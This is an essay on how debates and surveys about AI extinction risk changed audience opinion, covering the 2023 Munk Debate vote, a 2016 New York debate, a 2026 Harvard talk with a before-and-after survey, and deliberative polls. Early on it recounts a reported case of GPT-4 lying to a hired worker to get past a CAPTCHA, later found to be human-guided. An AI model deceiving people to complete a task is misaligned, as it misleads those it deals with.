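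Mitchell accepted that AI could spread disinformation, magnify bias and perhaps disrupt economies. She didn't think any of this could end humanity, because institutions and technologies help protect societies from sudden shocks. She also accused the media of exaggerating what AI can do. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 lied to a worker it hired to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a human had guided the model with prompts and typed everything in.

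On stage, Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction distracts from AI's real risks, so she combined the sceptical position with the present-harms position. The ballot had no option for someone who agreed with Mitchell about priorities but with Bengio about the danger.

The debaters also disagreed about what the motion meant. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark saying his side argued only that the risk was "not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk negligible. On Tegmark's reading, someone who put the risk at 1% should have voted for the motion. Bengio said LeCun had admitted there was a problem by proposing ways to make AI safe. A listener could therefore agree with LeCun that engineers would solve the problem and still vote that AI posed a threat.

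### A swing of three points

At the start, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said the debate could change their minds. At the end, 64% voted for and 36% against.

Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports this as a gain of 4% for the sceptics, but Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) now gives the swing as 3%. Rounding may explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6%, for example, would be 3.8 points. Three points is the better figure because it matches the published percentages and the organiser's current result. Some viewers saw a much larger swing because the debate video showed only 61% in favour at the end.

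Karl von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email. He didn't know how many had replied.

Missing votes alone could have produced the whole swing. Suppose 100 people voted at the start, 67 for and 33 against, and nobody changed their mind. If a share *d* of the supporters ignored the email and all the opponents answered it, the share in favour would be:

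67 × (1 − d) ÷ [67 × (1 − d) + 33]

The result would be about 65% (60.3 ÷ 93.3) if a tenth of the supporters dropped out, and 64%, the published figure, if an eighth did.

Missing votes could also have hidden a larger swing. If everyone who ended up in favour replied but only nine in ten of those against did, the true share in favour was about 61.5%. Von Wendt counted almost a tie in a show of hands among the people sitting behind the stage, which suggests that the sceptics may have done better than the email vote indicates, but those seats held only a small part of the audience.

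Munk Debates (2023) also carried a summary saying that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But 3% was the net change, meaning the difbetween the shares who switched in each direction. Even if everyone voted both times, between 3% and 69% could have switched, with the upper figure reached if 36% left the "yes" side and 33% joined it. The result therefore doesn't show that the 92% who said they were open to persuasion were wrong about themselves.

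A side that starts with more votes has more to lose. If 9% of the people on each side changed their minds at random, the sceptics would lose about 3 of their 33 points and gain about 6 of their opponents' 67. That net gain of about three points would win them the debate, even though they had not argued any better.

### How viewers explained the result

Von Wendt takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously and had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He offered several explanations for the result, which he called highly speculative. Mitchell rejected the danger so completely that LeCun, who accepted that superhuman AI was possible, may have seemed moderate. Mitchell's points were also familiar, such as that people have always feared new technology. Newcomers may have found it harder to follow why a machine would seek power.

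In MLST's *Munk debate on AI commentary*, two sceptical viewers, Tim Scarfe and David Foster, found the arguments for an existential threat largely speculative. They complained that Tegmark talked about AI's "blast radius" without giving a credible account of how AI would cause extinction.

One commenter on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but still moved towards Bengio. The commenter already knew and agreed with the sceptics' points, so only Bengio's were new. A debater can win over listeners who think the other side argued better, so a swing in the vote isn't a reliable measure of who had the stronger arguments.

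Even attentive viewers can misremember what an expert said. In his first summary, von Wendt wrote that Bengio put the probability of an existential catastrophe at between 10% and 50%. Someone, apparently Bengio himself, replied that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Readers who saw the summary but not the correction would have thought Bengio far more certain of catastrophe than he had said.

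### Other debates and other motions

Opinion moved much further at a 2016 debate in New York, held by Intelligence Squared US and the 92nd Street Y, on the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence." Vice reports that support in the hall rose from 30% to 59%, opposition fell from 41% to 30%, and the undecided share fell from 29% to 11%.

Andrew Keen, a critic of the internet industry, spoke for the motion and asked what people would do once machines had taken most jobs. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, also spoke for it. He complained that people had built a kind of religion around AI, and pointed out that translation programs depend on huge numbers of documents translated by people. James Hughes and Martine Rothblatt opposed the motion, arguing that technology had always improved people's lives and that AI would continue to do so. Neither Keen nor Lanier argued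 that AI would kill everyone, so voters who supported the motion had heard a case closer to Bender's than to Hinton's.

Much of the change probably came from people who were undecided at the start. The figures would be the same if every undecided voter had joined the supporters and 11% of the audience had moved from opposing the motion to being undecided, with no opponent becoming a supporter. But at least one opponent did become a supporter, the Vice reporter, who had arrived optimistic about AI.

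Munk Debates published no undecided share, which may be one reason its swing was smaller. Excluding undecided voters, support in New York rose from 42% to 66%, still a far bigger change than in Toronto. It may also be easier to persuade people to distrust a promise than to change their minds about extinction.

Online voters disagreed with the New York audience, casting 57 votes for the motion and 87 against. Vice reports no online vote from before the debate, so these viewers may also have moved towards the motion. They may have been keener on technology to begin with, or less affected by the reactions of people around them.

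A motion can also combine a danger with a remedy. The Soho Forum's *Susan Schneider vs. Jobst Landgrebe* (2023) lists a debate on whether AI threatens humanity's survival in a way "that must be actively addressed". Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* gives a version in which the threat must be addressed "by government". Someone who fears extinction but distrusts regulators might support the first version and reject the second. A vote on either would be a poor measure of how many people in the audience believed in the danger.

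### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the book for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took audience questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, partly from academic colleagues. One was that language models might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

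In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that 129 of about 180 attendees completed an anonymous survey before the event and 113 completed one afterwards. They matched the answers of 89 people who completed both. Comparing each person's answers avoids the main problem with the Munk vote, where different people may have voted each time.

The survey used an adapted version of the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but people were told to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded". They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

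The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 to a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same range. If upward and downward moves were equally likely, at least 29 of the 35 changes would be upward only about once in 17,000 trials, so chance is very unlikely to explain the shift.

In their abstract, Kestin and Soares emphasise the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the effect look about three times as large as the change in the mean. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and with ranges this wide, a few people moving up one range can raise the median by 20 points.

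People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

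One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. Familiarity made no significant difference to people's first estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved further. They probably did so because most of the arguments were new to them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts were better able to appreciate objections such as the one about language models. But only two of the ten experts changed their answer, and although both went down, two people moving at random would do the same a quarter of the time.

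The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event. Some people who had just changed their minds may have decided they hadn't known much before, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they are.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among people with little prior familiarity. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs rather than become confused. The increase doesn't show that the new estimates were more accurate, because a persuasive speaker can make people surer of something false.

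### What else could explain the Harvard result

Soares was the speaker, co-wrote the paper, and runs an organisation that wants the public to take this danger seriously. His stake in the result doesn't make the figures wrong, but he and Kestin also chose the survey's wording and analysed the answers.

Like Georgiadis's surveys, this one had no control group. People who had just spent an hour with Soares may have given higher answers because they knew what he hoped to hear, though anonymity would have reduced that pressure.

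The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Agreement had little room to rise, and reached 96% after the talk. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%.

The 40 people who answered only the first survey are less of a problem, because even if none of them changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 who answered it would still be about 4.4 points.

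The estimates also differ from ordinary p(doom) figures because they are conditional on companies proceeding largely unimpeded. Suppose someone puts the risk at 70% if nobody restrains the companies and 10% if somebody does, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Their overall estimate is 40%, but the survey would record 70%.

### One speaker or two sides

Soares raised his audience's estimates when he spoke alone at Harvard, while Bengio and Tegmark lost votes when they faced opponents in Toronto. This is weak evidence that warnings persuade people only when nobody answers them, because the two events took place almost three years apart, had different audiences, and measured different things. Someone in Toronto whose estimate fell from 60% to 20% could have kept voting for the motion, so the vote would have missed a change that the Harvard estimates would have shown.

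Kestin and Soares call their conversation two-sided, but no sceptic was on stage to press an objection after Soares answered it. Psychologists also call a message two-sided when a single speaker raises the other side's points. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues played American soldiers one of two talks arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One talk gave only the reasons for this view, and the other also mentioned Japan's weaknesses. The two talks were about equally persuasive overall. The two-sided talk worked better on soldiers who had expected a short war, while the one-sided talk worked better on those who already expected a long one.

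A two-sided message can also hold up better against later counterarguments. In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis reported an experiment in which students heard a talk arguing that the Soviet Union would not be able to produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. One version of the talk was one-sided, and the other mentioned opposing arguments. A week later, some of the students heard the opposite case, which removed nearly all the effect of the one-sided version but much less of the effect of the other. By raising objections, Kestin may have helped Soares's audience to resist LeCun's arguments later. The Harvard survey can't show whether he did, because it ended that evening.

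### Balanced briefings and random selection

A deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, avoids several of these problems. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then give participants briefing papers that advocates of different views have checked. Participants discuss the subject in small groups, question competing experts and answer the same survey again. Some organisers also survey a comparison group that doesn't take part, to see whether opinion would have changed anyway. A citizens' assembly is similar, but its members usually meet for longer and write recommendations together.

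In 2023 Meta and researchers at Stanford University held a deliberative poll on AI, in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met in online groups to discuss how chatbots should behave. They didn't discuss whether AI could cause human extinction, so their answers can't settle how balanced briefings affect views of catastrophe. Meta makes chatbots, so it had an interest in both the choice of subject and the result.

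A deliberative poll on AI catastrophe would need briefing papers that Hinton, Bender and LeCun could all accept as fair. If the organisers invited only people who expect catastrophe and people who don't, they would repeat the problem with the Toronto motion and leave out those who accept the danger but would deal with present harms first. They would also have to ask about likelihood and priority separately, since a participant might come to think extinction more likely and still want the government to deal with deepfakes first.
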